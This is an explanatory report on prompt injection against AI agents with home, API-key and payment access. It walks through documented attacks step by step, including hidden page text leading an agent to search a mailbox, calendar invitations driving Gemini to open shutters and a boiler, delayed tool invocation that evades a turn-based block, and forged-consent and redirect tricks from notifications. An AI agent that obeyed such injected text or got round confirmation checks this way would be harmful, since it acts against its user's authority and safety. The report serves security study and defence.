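# Prompt injection against AI agents that control homes, hold API keys or spend money

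## What is prompt injection, and why can a web page or message give orders to an AI agent?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker writes text that the model will read, and the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of those of the people entitled to direct it. In a chatbot that can only answer questions, the usual result is a bad answer. The attack can do more harm with an AI agent, because the attacker can also direct how the agent uses its tools. An agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that let it read or change things outside the conversation, such as a mailbox, a thermostat or a shop's checkout.

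The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had just shown that OpenAI's GPT-3 would abandon a translation task if the passage contained an order to write something else, even when the developer's instructions warned of such tricks. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) named the problem after SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. He saw the same cause in both, since developers were building prompts by joining their own instructions and a stranger's text into one string. Within days, Twitter users were making a recruitment company's GPT-3 bot post whatever they liked.

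Those early cases were direct prompt injection, in which the attacker typed into the system and the victim was the developer, whose instructions the model dropped. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks that place instructions in content the agent reads for its user, who is often the victim. The researchers made it work against Bing's GPT-4-based chat assistant and against code-completion tools. Text hidden from human visitors to a web page was enough to affect the assistant in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser. They also listed other routes, including an email that an assistant processes, code from a public repository, an image, and a snippet that the user copies from a website and pastes into a chat. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's computer or account for any of these.

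### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works. Other agents follow the same basic cycle. A program sends the model text containing the developer's instructions, a list of the available tools, and the user's request. The model processes this text as tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, and generates more tokens. Its output is either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values to pass to it.

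The surrounding program, not the model, carries out the tool call. It adds the result to the end of the text it sent before and sends all of it to the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a message for the user.

A model's context is all the text it receives at a given step. In Codex, each new context normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and Codex adds the user's next message to the end. So a paragraph that the agent read at its second step is usually still in the context at its twentieth, and when the user sends another message. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

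**Example: a page about dishwashers**

A user asks an agent to summarise a web page about repairing a dishwasher. The agent has tools to fetch web pages, search the user's mailbox and send email. Somebody has added a paragraph to the page in type too small to notice. It is worded as a request from the user to find the latest bank statement in the mailbox and send it to an outside address.

1. The program builds the first context from the developer's instructions, the descriptions of the three tools and the request for a summary.
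2. The model responds with a call to the fetching tool, giving the page's address. This is the right choice.
3. The program downloads the page and appends its text to the context, including the small paragraph. The type size that hid the paragraph from human readers makes no difference here.
4. The program queries the model again. The context now holds two passages that read like requests, one from the user and one from a stranger.
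5. The model may simply write the summary. In this case it produces a call to the mailbox tool, with a search for bank statements.
6. The program checks that the tool exists and that the call has the right form. Both checks pass. The program has no confirmation step, in which the user would have to approve the action, so it runs the search with the user's own login.

The program carried out the action specified in the model's output, and the mailbox accepted a valid login, so no component malfunctioned in the ordinary sense.

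Step 5 could well have turned out differently. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested models in nearly the same situation, where an agent with a file of secrets had to summarise a page that contained a hidden command to upload the file. With a plain injected command, most of the models sent the file in 0 to 2 percent of attempts, and one did so in 26 percent. Whether a model would still refuse when faced with a more careful attacker depends on which cues it relies on to refuse.

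### Why labels do not settle who may give orders

Developers do label the text. Bolin explains that in OpenAI's interface, each item in the initial prompt has a role. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. Tool results are added to the context as a separate type of item. The model is supposed to use these results but not follow instructions in them.

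*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found that all the attacks they describe on the layer where agents use tools have the same cause. Agents treat outside content as if it had high authority, although it should rank below the developer, the operator and the user.

Prompt injection is hard to fix because language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, which developers use to prevent SQL injection. A parameterised query sends the command and the stranger's text to the database separately, so the database can never run the text as a command. Willison hoped in 2022 for something similar in language models, but by April 2023 he had concluded that it was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article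 by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model has no separate place for instructions and data. It processes both as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. A role label is more tokens in that sequence. Training can make a model tend to give weight to the label, but no mechanism forces it to.

Ye and colleagues measured how weak the tendency can be. They wrapped each of a set of ordinary web passages in the labels for five different roles, then trained a simple classifier, called a role probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical across labels, the probe could learn only the label's effect. They then tested it on text that sounded like a user's but was labeled as tool output. In three of the models, the probe still put the probability of "user" at between 79 and 88 percent, which suggests that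 the way the text sounded affected the models' internal activity more than the label did.

Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the probe found the least of this confusion to 70 percent where it found the most. That is a correlation, but another of their tests suggests that the confusion helps attacks succeed. When they reworded injected text to keep its argument but remove the style of the role it imitated, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent.

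The finding affects how much anyone should trust a refusal. If a model refuses an injected command because it recognises that the text came from a web page, the wording makes no difference, but if it refuses because the command resembles attacks from its training, it may obey a reworded version. Ye and colleagues think current defences rely on this resemblance. They cite tests from 2025 in which human attackers succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

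### Jailbreaks and scams

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its maker's rules, for instance to get instructions for making a weapon. A jailbreak needs no third party. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for someone else, even though their own users could lose data. However, Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection if the user imitates a more privileged role, such as the system's own instructions.

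A scam relies on false information. If a dishonest shop lists a counterfeit camera as genuine and an agent buys it, the agent is mistaken about the camera but is still following only its user's request.

An order can also come with facts that are all true. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, tested a provider who controls only the text attached to its own offer, knows nothing about the user and changes none of the facts about the offer. The provider used that text to direct the agent to keep the offer in the foreground and connect it to whatever the agent knew of the user's needs. With GPT-5 as the assistant, users accepted the provider's offer more often in all 18 combinations of environment and user model. The average gain ranged from 33.7 to 77.4 percentage points across three environments. Language models simulated the users, so the size of the effect on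 human shoppers is unknown. Whatever its size, permission to publish a product description does not include permission to direct a customer's agent.

OpenAI tends to play down the difference. Its *Understanding prompt injections* classes the attack as a form of social engineering, the manipulation of people into acting against their own interests. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), also from OpenAI, adds that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* (December 2025) called the company's comparison with scams misleading. The comparison seems fair as a description of how attackers now write. It is less useful for finding a remedy, because checking the facts can expose a scam but would have found nothing false in the offers that Wang and colleagues studied.

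### The confused deputy

Security researchers have known about a related problem for decades. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

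Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its operators and its user, and no way to keep them apart. It used the operators' permission to do the user's bidding. The agent in the dishwasher example is in a similar position. It acts with its owner's login, on text that partly comes from a stranger. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the point in current terms: a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised. (A credential is a secret that proves who is asking, such as a password.)

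Hardy's solution was for the user to hand the compiler a "capability" instead of a file name. A capability is an object that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it, so a user with no right to the billing file would have none to hand over. Some agent designs borrow from this tradition by keeping instructions separate from data. David C doubts that such a fix will ever be possible for the language model itself, which he calls "inherently confusable". On that view, developers can make injection rarer and limit the damage, but should look for another technology where the remaining risk is too high.

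### What each harm requires

If the model follows an attacker's instructions, the damage depends on what its tools can do. David C suggests assuming the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. Different harms require different things beyond this access.

Theft of data needs three things at once, which Willison named the "lethal trifecta":

- untrusted content, meaning anything in the context that an outsider could have written
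- access to private data, which includes passwords and API keys (an API key lets a program use an online service and charges the use to the key's owner)
- a way to send information out.

Moving private data to a place where the attacker can read it is called exfiltration. Any tool that can request a web address meets this third condition, because the address itself can contain the stolen data. Loading an image or showing the user a link to click can serve the same purpose. The dishwasher agent meets all three conditions, and it would probably still meet them if its owner removed the email tool, because the tool that fetches pages also sends requests to outside servers. Willison argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three conditions, and that exfiltration is generally the easiest to remove.

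To make an agent operate a device or make a payment, an attacker only needs the agent to read untrusted content and have a tool that can take that action. The attack doesn't need to send out any private data. Researchers used calendar invitations this way to get Google's Gemini assistant to switch on a boiler. A shopping agent with a stored card is vulnerable in the same way. Blocking outbound data does little to protect either agent. Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI began rolling out for ChatGPT in June 2026, limits the outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker, but OpenAI says that injected text can still affect the answers.

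Sources show some disagreement about the two-part condition. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties in a session: (A) it processes untrustworthy inputs, (B) it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and (C) it can change things or communicate with the outside. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule because his own trifecta covered only theft, while "changing state" includes other harmful actions. In a later addition to the same piece, he objected that the rule marks the combination of A and C as safe, even though it can do harm without any private data.

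For homes and payments, the dispute is mostly about what counts as sensitive. A door lock or a stored card is a sensitive system (B), and using it changes something (C), so a single tool has both properties. Meta's rule then gives the right warning, but it gives no warning about the heating if the developer has classified it as a harmless convenience.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model sets out who could attack a system and what they would need. Chu describes the adversary by position, knowledge, goal and persistence, but leaves out the victim's behaviour. That matters here because an attack that works when someone asks for a summary is more dangerous than one that works only if the same person also approves a strange payment. Adding the victim's behaviour gives five parts, which are enough to compare attacks on homes, keys and money.

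| Part | What it records | In the dishwasher example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Who writes the text, and what they know and control | Someone who can edit the page and knows nothing about the user |
| Entry point | Where the text gets into the context | The web page that the agent fetches |
| Access needed | The data, tools and permissions that the agent must already have | Mailbox search and any tool that can send data out |
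| User's part | What the user has to do, or fail to notice | Ask for a summary; the program seeks no approval |
| Gain | What the attacker ends up with | A bank statement |

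## How can a calendar invitation or phone notification operate the devices in a home?

If an AI assistant can read a calendar and control the heating, a stranger who can add an event to the calendar may be able to control the heating too. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed this in *Invitation Is All You Need!* by putting instructions for Google's assistant, Gemini, in the titles of Google Calendar invitations. WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) reports that in a Tel Aviv apartment, the attack turned off the lights, rolled up the shutters on four windows and turned on the boiler.

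### From the invitation to the window

The researchers describe Gemini as a group of agents under an orchestrator, though it looks like a single assistant to its user. The orchestrator is the language model that talks to the user, plans the work and calls the other agents. The Google Calendar agent has tools that list, create and delete events. The Google Home agent, available through the Gemini app on a phone, has tools for lights, thermostats, locks and other appliances.

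The attack on the windows goes like this:

1. The attacker sends the victim a meeting invitation. Its title tells Gemini to open the window through Google Home, but only after the user says "thanks" or something similar.
2. The invitation appears in the victim's calendar. Under the most permissive calendar setting, this happens even if the victim never responds to it.
3. The victim asks Gemini about the week's events. The orchestrator calls the calendar agent, which fetches them.
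4. The calendar agent returns the list, including the planted title, and the list becomes part of the orchestrator's context. Gemini answers the question. Nothing in the home has moved yet.
5. The victim thanks Gemini. The orchestrator processes the conversation again, with the title still in it.
6. The orchestrator calls the Google Home agent, and the window opens.

The attacker could control the boiler and the lights in the same way. The attacker needed an ordinary computer and the victim's email address, and did not have to directly access the phone, the Google account or the software that runs the window.

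The titles were in plain English, with a few marks added to imitate the end of the calendar data. The text after those marks looked less like a meeting name and more like an order. This resembles the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured in other models.

### Why the rule between agents did not stop it

Gemini had two rules that should have made this harder. Only the orchestrator could launch another agent, so the calendar agent could not call the Google Home agent. Each agent also kept its context private and passed only its output to the orchestrator.

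The attack broke neither rule. The calendar agent returned a list of events with their titles, as it should, and one title contained an instruction. The orchestrator then called the Google Home agent, which it had permission to do.

The rules controlled which agents each agent could call, but not whose instructions the orchestrator was following when it made a permitted call. Like the compiler in Hardy's story, the orchestrator was a confused deputy because it used the owner's authority over the house to carry out a stranger's request.

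Nassi and colleagues recommend private contexts and a ban on agents calling each other, but Gemini already had versions of both when their attack succeeded. It seems more useful to have the assistant ask for confirmation before any operation that involves data from outside, whichever agent makes the call, as they also suggest.

### What delayed tool invocation adds

The attacker made Gemini wait for a "thank you" before opening the window to get past another of Google's safeguards. In this method, called delayed tool invocation, an injected instruction triggers a tool only after the user's next ordinary reply.

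Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, found the method in November 2023 while testing Bard, as Google then called Gemini. He published it in February 2024 in *Google Gemini*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He had noticed that injected text could make the assistant search for flights, hotels and YouTube videos immediately, but could not make it open the user's email or documents.

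Rehberger concluded that Google was blocking sensitive tools during any turn in which untrusted content entered the context. A turn is one user message and everything the assistant does in response. The block ended with the turn, but the injected text stayed in the conversation. Rehberger emailed himself an instruction to take effect at the user's next request. He had Gemini read the email and then asked it something else. Gemini found a document about cats in his Google Drive and brought its contents into the chat.

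The delay therefore moves the tool call into a turn that the block does not cover, and puts a new message from the user just before the call. According to Rehberger, in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, the model then treats the action as something the user directly asked for.

"Thanks" is a useful trigger for an attacker because people say it without thinking and it contains no request. In one demonstration that WIRED describes, Gemini asked whether it could do anything else, the user answered "no", and the phone opened the Zoom app and started a video call. Almost any English word would also trigger one of the attacks on the calendar.

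Rehberger thought the damage was limited when he first published the method, because Google had closed the route he knew of for getting data out of the chat. He warned that the impact would be high if Gemini gained a tool that could write or post content. The Google Home agent gives Gemini a comparable ability, because it can operate devices in a house.

In late 2024, he used the method to save false information to Gemini's long-term memory, including that he was 102 years old. Google rated that problem low in both likelihood and impact. By the time Nassi and colleagues reported their attacks in February 2025, Google had known about delayed tool invocation for about 15 months.

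### What the researchers demonstrated

The paper covers 14 scenarios. In three of them, the attacker controls the windows, the boiler or the lights in a home. The others are abusive messages, spam, phishing, disinformation, a worm that would spread by email, deleting or adding calendar events, downloading a file to the phone, finding the user's location, streaming the user's video over Zoom, stealing meeting details, and stealing email subjects.

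Nassi and colleagues describe their own working demonstrations of 11 of these, including all three attacks on the home. The phishing scenario extends the spam attack, in which Gemini showed the user a link that the attacker had chosen. The worm extends the theft of email subjects. For disinformation, they rely on Rehberger's work on Gemini's memory.

The researchers ran every experiment on their own accounts, against Google's real products. This is stronger evidence than a test on a simulated assistant, because the attacks had to get past whatever protection Google was using at the time. However, the researchers do not report how many attempts each attack took, so their results show that the attacks could succeed but not how often one would succeed against a household. The paper's risk scores do not provide that rate, since they measure the effort an attack needs and the harm it could do.

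The paper describes the window attack as opening the windows, while WIRED describes shutters rolling up, which sounds a little less dramatic. None of the 14 scenarios involves a door lock.

Andy Wen, a senior director of security product management at Google, told WIRED that the researchers had changed the default setting for who can add invitations to a calendar. The researchers replied that they had carried out some of the 14 attacks through email subjects or document titles. That answers Google's objection for those attacks, but in the paper all three attacks on the home arrive through the calendar.

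A Google Calendar setting determines which attackers can add an invitation to the user's calendar. The calendar can accept invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds by email. Choosing known senders should keep out a stranger, but it might not keep out a spouse, a boss or a former friend, all of whom the researchers list as possible attackers. As a reason not to choose it, they also cite Google's warning that the setting may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts.

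### Google's first round of fixes

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on February 22, 2025, and agreed to its request for 90 days to prepare a response. They presented the work publicly that August. Wen told WIRED that no malicious hackers had exploited the flaws.

Google made three main changes:

- **Confirmations.** Gemini must get the user's explicit approval for risky operations, including those that control devices, use data from Gmail or Google Drive, or move from one app to another.
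- **Link handling.** Google improved the part of the system that detects and removes suspicious web addresses. This is aimed at the attacks that used a link to locate the user, start a download or send out private data.
- **Content classifiers.** These are filters that look for malicious instructions in the material Gemini reads.

The changes are part of a wider plan that Google set out in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025). The plan also includes notices that tell users when a defence has acted. In one of Google's examples, a user asks Gemini to summarise a file that contains suspicious content. Google removes Gemini's response and shows a yellow banner explaining the removal.

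Confirmation is the most important change for the home because it directly addresses the delay. If Gemini needs the user's confirmation to open the window, a "thank you" for the calendar summary should no longer be enough.

Google tested the changes by rerunning the researchers' attacks, along with many variations, and said that the defences held, but it published no figures. Its statement called the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had used them to roll up the shutters in a real apartment. A better test of the fixes came from outside the company.

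### Messages read aloud from notifications

*Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes an attempt to get past the new defences. It was published by SafeBreach, the security company where Yair, a co-author of the calendar paper, works. The attempt targeted Gemini's voice assistant on Android phones, which can read a user's notifications aloud.

A notification often contains part of a message, and the sender writes that message. When the user asks Gemini to read the notifications, the text enters the context in the same way as the title of a calendar event. The message can come through WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram, ordinary SMS or any other app that produces notifications. Here is how the two attacks compare, using the parts of a threat model:

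| Part | Calendar invitation (Nassi and colleagues) | Notification (SafeBreach) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Someone who knows the victim's email address and can get an event into the calendar | Someone who can make a notification appear on the victim's phone |
| Entry point | The event's title | The text of the message |
| Access needed | Gemini can read the calendar and use Google Home | Gemini can read notifications and use Google Home |
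| User's part | Ask about events, then thank Gemini | Ask for notifications, then say "yes" to a question that sounds harmless |
| Gain | Control of windows, boiler or lights | The same |

A voice assistant also makes it easier for an attacker to get the victim to reply. When Gemini asks a question, it turns on the microphone and waits for an answer. If an attacker can make it ask one, the user will usually say something back.

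Some of the attacks needed no reply from the victim and no tool. SafeBreach made Gemini read out messages that nobody had sent and attribute them to people the victim knew. The attacker didn't have to know a contact's name, because Gemini could take one from the other notifications. A driver who hears a fake message from a manager asking for files to be uploaded can't easily check the screen.

Operating the home was harder than before. SafeBreach first tried plain delayed invocation, instructing Gemini to open the window when the user next said "yes" or "thanks". Gemini refused every time. SafeBreach does not say how many times it tried, but the refusals are still good evidence that Google's changes had stopped the original method.

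The researcher then tested when Gemini would still act. It opened the window when the user directly asked it to, and also when the injected text made it ask whether the user wanted the window open and the user answered "yes". SafeBreach inferred that a security check was comparing Gemini's last output with the user's reply to see whether the reply made sense as permission. This is an informed guess, because Google has not published how the check worked.

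### How a "yes" can approve something else

The check dealt with the unexplained "thanks", which was grounds for refusal because it followed a calendar summary and did not answer any question about a window. But a "yes" straight after a question about the window looks like clear consent.

However, the check could only use what the system had recorded. SafeBreach found ways to add a question about the window to the recorded conversation in a form the user would not understand or hear. The user heard a different, harmless question and said "yes", and the system took that answer as permission to open the window. SafeBreach calls this "Fake Context Alignment".

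Tricking a user into approving an action is a bit like getting someone to sign a form in a language they can't read by telling them it is a delivery receipt. The signature is real, and the file contains a question and a matching answer, but it doesn't show what the person thought they were agreeing to.

This gap between the record and what the person perceives may be small on a screen, where the user can usually read most of what the model has written. It can be much wider with a voice assistant, because the system keeps a written version of the conversation while the user hears a spoken one, and the two can differ. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* calls hands-free use, such as driving, the most worrying case, because a driver relies almost entirely on the spoken version.

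The attack also depended on the attacker wording the confirmation question. A confirmation is supposed to require a person's approval before the model acts, but the injected text controlled both the question in the record and the question the user heard. SafeBreach recommends that developers track every channel between the assistant and the user, including output the user does not notice.

### What the false consent made possible

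With this method, SafeBreach could again control windows, the boiler and lights through Google Home. The method also made Gemini save information to its long-term memory and set up a recurring task, which SafeBreach says its earlier calendar attacks had failed to do. In one demonstration, a user who thought they were answering a routine question agreed to let Gemini remember their name as "Danny". In another, Gemini scheduled a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 p.m.

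Both effects could outlast the conversation that caused them. Gemini's memory is tied to the user's Google account rather than to one phone, so SafeBreach warns that a single notification could affect what Gemini does on the user's tablet, computer or smart speaker. A recurring task that operated the heating would be worrying, but SafeBreach did not report testing one.

Google had begun checking web addresses before Gemini opened them. In the Zoom demonstration, SafeBreach got past this check with an address that counted as safe but redirected the phone to another, which started a video call. This result calls for a little more caution, because the researcher had set up the test phone for the recording so that SafeBreach's own web address led to a local server. A real attacker would need control of a website with a clean record, which SafeBreach argues is not hard to get.

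SafeBreach reported its findings to Google on August 17, 2025, the same month the calendar attacks became public. On November 14, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated the issues SafeBreach reported. SafeBreach published the details on June 3, 2026.

A classifier tries to recognise the malicious message, so it should protect users from the attacks SafeBreach reported and similar ones. But SafeBreach does not mention any change to how Gemini decides that a user has agreed to something. If that process stayed the same, a message that got past the classifier might again cause Gemini to act as if the user had agreed. Google has written that a company cannot solve indirect prompt injection once and for all.

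### Later findings and other assistants

Rehberger may have found another way around the first round of fixes. He gave a talk, *Your Agent Works For Me Now* (2026), at a security conference in March 2026. According to a summary of the transcript, ai-era.pages.dev's *Your Agent Works for Me Now* (2026), he used a document and delayed tool invocation to make a Google Home speaker play a short message. The summary describes this as a bypass of Google's fix for the calendar attacks, but it is not very reliable, since it also presents delayed tool invocation as a new discovery two years after Rehberger first published it. It says he reported the problem but not whether Google has fixed it. Playing a message on a speaker is much less serious than opening a window, although the path from document to device is similar.

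The calendar and notification attacks targeted the Gemini apps and the Gemini-powered version of Google Assistant. Neither project names Gemini for Home, the newer replacement for Google Assistant on speakers and displays, as a target. Google advertises that Gemini for Home understands indirect requests. For example, a user upstairs can mention that they are about to cook and ask for the lights by the stove, and Gemini will turn on the kitchen lights. This could make a security check harder to design, because the check can't require users to name the exact device if the assistant is supposed to work out what they mean.

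No prompt injection attack on Alexa+, the version of Amazon's assistant built on large language models, appears to be public. BGR's *Can Your Amazon Alexa Devices Be Hacked?* describes several older attacks on Alexa, from 2018 to 2020, including a malicious add-on that could trick users into saying their passwords aloud. Those attacks exploited ordinary software flaws or the user's trust, so they provide little evidence about whether Alexa+ would follow an instruction hidden in a message.

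Nassi and colleagues warn that Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, could allow an attack that requires no action by the victim. It can summarise notifications as they arrive, so a model may process a stranger's message before the user has asked for anything. The researchers did not test such an attack, and a misleading summary would not by itself give anyone control of a home. Neither their project nor SafeBreach's tested Siri or Home Assistant, the open-source home automation system, so the Gemini results do not show how either would handle a planted instruction.

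## How much danger is a household in?

For most homes, who the attacker is matters more than how clever the injected text is. A stranger who has only an email address would struggle to make use of a window that opens, because they don't know where the house is and can't choose when the victim thanks the assistant. A former partner may know the address, the devices and the victim's working hours.

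### Who would do it, and what they must know

Nassi and colleagues list several kinds of people with a motive. A burglar might want a door unlocked or a window opened. A boss or spouse might want to know where the victim is, and an obsessive fan might want live video of a celebrity. They all need the victim's email address, and anything else they need depends on their goal.

A burglar needs more than the other attackers do, because burglary requires knowing the street address and being nearby when the window opens, preferably with nobody home. The calendar attack helps little with the timing, which depends on the victim. Another demonstration located the victim through the phone's internet address, but this usually identifies only a town or neighbourhood rather than a street address.

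A stalker or former partner starts with several advantages. Google Calendar may already treat this person as a known sender because of old emails and invitations. Someone who has lived in the house also knows which devices it has, and perhaps the names the owner uses for them in voice commands. This attacker may want to frighten the owner rather than get in. Heating that comes on at night, or lights that go off for no reason, could frighten a person who lives alone.

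A prankster doesn't care whose house it is. Nassi and colleagues point out that sending the same invitation to more people takes almost no extra effort. Many recipients would have no connected boiler, or a calendar that rejects invitations from strangers, but a prankster doesn't need a high success rate. The harm is usually easy to undo, although a person who is away might not notice a running boiler for hours or days.

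### Which devices ask for a PIN

The devices that would help a burglar most tend to have the strongest checks. Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a guide for device makers, sets the rules for Google Assistant. To get Google's certification, a maker must require a PIN before the assistant does any of the following:

- unlocks a door or disarms an alarm
- switches off a camera
- opens a door, garage, gate or window
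- restarts or reconfigures a router.

Lights, boilers and shutters are not on the list, though a maker can choose to require a PIN for them too.

Google advises makers of security devices not to rely on a plain "yes". SafeBreach's notification attack shows why, since it got a "yes" from a user who had heard a different question. An attacker who doesn't know the PIN can't include it in injected text. A user could still be tricked into speaking the PIN, but a request for a security code is much harder to disguise as small talk.

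Gemini has gone further and refused some of these requests altogether. A support reply on Google's Nest Community forum says Gemini does not unlock doors or garages, while the older Google Assistant still can. According to Android Authority, the Gemini app opens the separate Google Home app for lock and camera actions. The lock maker Nuki tells customers they can no longer lock or unlock their doors by voice through Google Home, and blames the switch to Gemini and a limitation around PINs.

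Alexa's door-unlocking feature is off by default, and the owner must enable it in the Alexa app. The owner must then set a four-digit PIN and speak it before Alexa will unlock the door (Schlage, 2023). Amazon also requires the owner to opt in to disarming alarms by voice and to give a code every time.

Access to cameras matters more to a stalker than to a burglar. Amazon's *Understand Smart Home Security Add-ons* lists functions for viewing a camera's feed and having Alexa send a snapshot from it. Assistants can also reach a growing number of devices. Wilmot (2026), in *Alexa+ just got a major free update*, reported in July that Amazon was expanding Alexa+'s smart-home features and its connections to other companies' products.

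The PIN rules have some gaps. Windows are on Google's list, yet Nassi and colleagues got Gemini to open one, and they do not mention a PIN. That may be because the rule doesn't cover motorised shutters, which WIRED and TechRadar's *Not so smart anymore* described in their accounts of the attack.

The rule also depends on how the owner has registered the device. In *This action requires a security code*, a thread on the Home Assistant forum, an owner who had trouble with the PIN setting describes registering a front-door lock with Google Assistant as a different type of device. An owner who does this for convenience may remove the check without realizing it was a safeguard.

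A PIN also does nothing to stop a former partner who remembers it.

### Easier ways in

The lock maker Tedee notes that its PIN applies only to voice commands. Anyone who can log in to the Google Home app or Tedee's own app can unlock the door without one. So a former partner who still has access can open the door from a phone at any time. That is simpler and more reliable than hiding instructions in a calendar invitation, and it doesn't depend on what the victim says to an assistant.

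Tedee also imagines a burglar who phones the house and speaks the unlock command through the answering machine to a nearby smart speaker, though it admits that this may seem exaggerated. A camera that still has its factory password would give a stalker live video without going through an AI assistant, and a burglar with a crowbar can break into a house that has no smart devices.

Injection is most useful to an attacker who has lost these easier options. A victim who leaves an abusive partner may change the locks, the passwords and the PIN, but the former partner can still send an email, an invitation or a text message, which may be enough for an injection attack. Changing the passwords still comes first, but a person in this position should also check who can add events to the calendar and which devices the assistant can control. Nassi and colleagues advise all users to cut an assistant's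 permissions to the minimum.

### How the calendar study scores the risk

Nassi and colleagues rate the risk of 14 attacks with a method they adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They give each attack a likelihood and an impact, then use a grid to combine the two into a risk level from "very low" to "critical".

The likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. The table gives the scores for the attacks on the home, first without defences and then with a set of defences the researchers propose.

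| Factor | Without defences | With the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop or phone) | 1 (a cluster of GPUs, the chips that run AI models) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate or hacker) | 1 (someone with PhD-level skills in AI) |
| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (the victim's email address) | 0 (how the assistant's defences work inside) |
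| Preparation time | 3 (less than a day) | 0 (several months) |
| User's part | 2 (a common request) | 2 (a common request) |
| Average | 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5 | 7 ÷ 6 = 1.17 |
| Likelihood | Very likely | Unlikely |

"Very likely" starts at 2.4. "Unlikely" covers scores from 0.6 up to 1.2.

The researchers rate the financial, operational, safety and privacy damage separately and use the highest rating as the overall impact. Opening a window is rated "critical" for privacy, because someone could photograph the victim at home, and "severe" for safety, one step lower, because a burglar could climb in. Its overall impact is therefore critical, and because the attack is also very likely, so is the risk. The defences reduce that risk to medium. The boiler and the lights have a moderate impact, so their risk starts at high and falls to low with the defences.

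### How far to trust the scores

These numbers are judgements, and some are debatable. It seems odd that the chance of a photograph counts for more than the chance of a burglar. The researchers also rate the financial impact of an open window as negligible, although their safety rating assumes a burglar might use it. A burglary that cost the victim more than $10,000 would be critical on their financial scale.

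"Very likely" is also easy to misread, because none of the factors measures how many people want to carry out an attack. A burglar with a crowbar would score even higher. Ordinary equipment, no expertise, public knowledge, no preparation and no help from the victim score 3 points each, and having to wait until the house is empty scores 2. The average is 2.83, which makes a break-in "very likely" at almost any house, even though most houses aren't broken into on any given day.

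The paper's headline figure is that 73 percent of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but its text puts 10 of the 14 in that range, which is 71 percent. The mismatch probably arises because the table of scores has two rows for video streaming, one for calendar invitations and one for email. Counting both gives 11 of 15, or 73 percent.

Two individual ratings are also inconsistent. Disinformation has a minor impact in the text but a negligible one in the table. Downloading a file has a moderate safety rating but only a minor overall impact, which breaks the rule that the highest rating counts. Correcting the overall impact would move the download from medium to high risk and bring the count to 11 of 14. None of this changes the broad finding that most of the attacks were easy and several could do real harm.

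The scores with defences are more doubtful. Nassi and colleagues estimated what an attacker would need, rather than building an assistant with these defences and attacking it. They gave every class of attack the same six numbers, although five defences cover the attacks on the home and only one, a limit on how many tools the assistant can use without asking, covers the deletion of calendar events. It is hard to see why getting past one defence should take the same equipment, skill and time as getting past five.

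One more point on any factor would also make the risk from the window high instead of medium. The average would rise to 1.33, which counts as "moderately likely".

### Did attacks become as hard as the researchers expected?

The notification attacks offer a partial test. SafeBreach reported them less than two months after Google said it had deployed its new defences. Yair got past those defences by trial and error, and SafeBreach's account does not mention a GPU cluster or any inside knowledge of Gemini. The researchers' estimate of the time seems more accurate, since Paganini (2026) writes in *Fake Context Alignment* that Yair spent months on the project.

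The attack can be scored with the same six factors. Equipment and opportunity each get 3. Knowledge gets 2, because the attacker only needs to know how to reach the victim's phone, and preparation gets 0 because of the months of work. If expertise and the user's part both stay at 2, the average is 2.0, or "likely". A stricter scorer might give each a 1, because Yair is a specialist and the victim has to answer an unexpected question. The average would be 1.67, still "moderately likely". The risk from the window would then be high or very high, while the researchers had predicted medium.

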